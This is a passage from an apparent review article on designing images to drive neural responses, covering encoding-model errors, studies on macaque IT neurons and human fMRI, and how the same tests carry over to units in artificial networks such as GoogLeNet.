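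The smallest change to the image that raises this model's prediction by 1 is to increase x₁ by 0.1 and x₂ by 0.3. The prediction rises by 0.1 + 3 × 0.3 = 1, but the neuron's response rises by only 0.1. The image also looks unnatural, because the change in x₂ is 30 times its standard deviation across photographs. With a correct model, the smallest change would be to increase x₁ by 1, and the neuron's response would rise by 1. The faulty model would predict the effect of that image correctly, because x₂ has not changed.

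The experiments matched all three parts of this pattern. Models that predicted neurons' responses accurately could fail to control them, the failing models tended to add fine detail that had little effect on neurons, and some of them could still predict which images made with other models would work. The theory is simplified and linear, and the regression in these experiments penalises large weights, which should limit such errors. Wang and colleagues use the theory to predict how the remaining error depends on the number of photographs, the number of features and the noise in the recordings.

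*Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations* (2025) used a model to design subtle changes to natural scenes that strongly shifted the activity of targeted sites in macaque IT, with the effect concentrated on those sites. The measured effects agreed quantitatively with the model's predictions. The success of model-designed images seems to depend on whether the small changes that affect the model also affect the neuron.

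### Images for the human brain

In people, researchers usually measure responses with functional MRI, which tracks blood oxygen in small volumes that each contain many neurons. *NeuroVolve* (2025) searches for images whose predicted responses match a user-specified pattern. It uses encoding models for eight people, covering the visual cortex and the amygdala, a region involved in emotion. The models that guide the search use features from BLIP, a network trained on images and text. *NeuroVolve* checks the results for the visual cortex with a second set of models, built on CLIP.

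This check is more demanding than using the same model twice, because an image that scores well due to a flaw in one network may not score well in the other. It is also supported by the finding that models that are poor at generating effective images can still recognise those made by other models. But both sets of models were trained on the same people's responses to photographs, so they could share errors on images very unlike photographs. Only a new scan can show whether the region responds.

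Earlier studies did make new scans. *Human brain responses are modulated when exposed to optimized natural images* used BigGAN to generate 100 images for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, kept the classes with the best predicted responses, and then adjusted the remaining numbers in BigGAN's input code. Both natural images chosen by the model and synthetic ones changed the measured responses. However, the search always starts from an ImageNet class, even for a region that responds to something else.

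A conference abstract in the Vision Sciences Society's *Functional Organization of Visual Pathways 2* describes images generated by a diffusion model guided by the gradient of an encoding model. Twelve people who had not contributed data to the encoding model viewed the images in a scanner. The targeted regions responded strongly, and their preference for particular categories was clearer than with natural images. The images therefore captured something that different people's brains have in common. The targeted regions had known preferences, so the study is a better test of whether the method works than of whether it can discover new preferences.

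### From neurons to artificial units

Wang and Ponce also applied the two-generator design to artificial networks, where it is much easier to run. In every layer they tested, DeePSim images reached higher activations than BigGAN images, even for the output units of object classifiers. The gap was smaller in the last layers of a robust ResNet-50, but no convolutional network showed the parity between generators seen in PIT. DeePSim may lead partly because its code is a layer of a convolutional classifier. Still, a generator that suits neurons in PIT may not suit a unit in an artificial network, and vice versa.

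The control test could also be applied to channels in artificial networks. Oikarinen and Weng fitted a weighted sum of concepts to each channel, which serves as a simplified model of the channel, much as an encoding model does for a neuron. Researchers could make images that the weighted sum predicts will produce 11 different activations, then check whether the channel's actual activations match. This would test the description on images other than the photographs used to fit it.

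The case for natural-image priors applies less easily to artificial units. When an encoding model adds fine speckle that the neuron doesn't respond to, the speckle is an error in the model, and a prior that removes it makes the image a more accurate picture of what drives the neuron. An artificial unit is not a model of a separate neuron, so if it responds to speckle, the same prior would hide part of what drives it. In the invented example, the formula x₁ + 3x₂ would then be the unit itself, not a model of it.

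Synthetic images activated GoogLeNet's channels about ten times as strongly as photographs did, while the typical gain in V4 was 39%. Neurons have a maximum firing rate, but many artificial units have no maximum activation, so a search can push an artificial unit much further from its normal range. An artificial unit in a network like GoogLeNet also produces a single number per image, whereas neurons in PIT have distinct early and late responses.

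Recordings have so far provided little evidence about whether neurons have fooling images, because DeePSim and BigGAN both keep the search away from static and a recording session is too short to search over raw pixels. The failures of ordinary encoding models show that speckle that excites one artificial network usually does not excite a neuron, but other speckle might.
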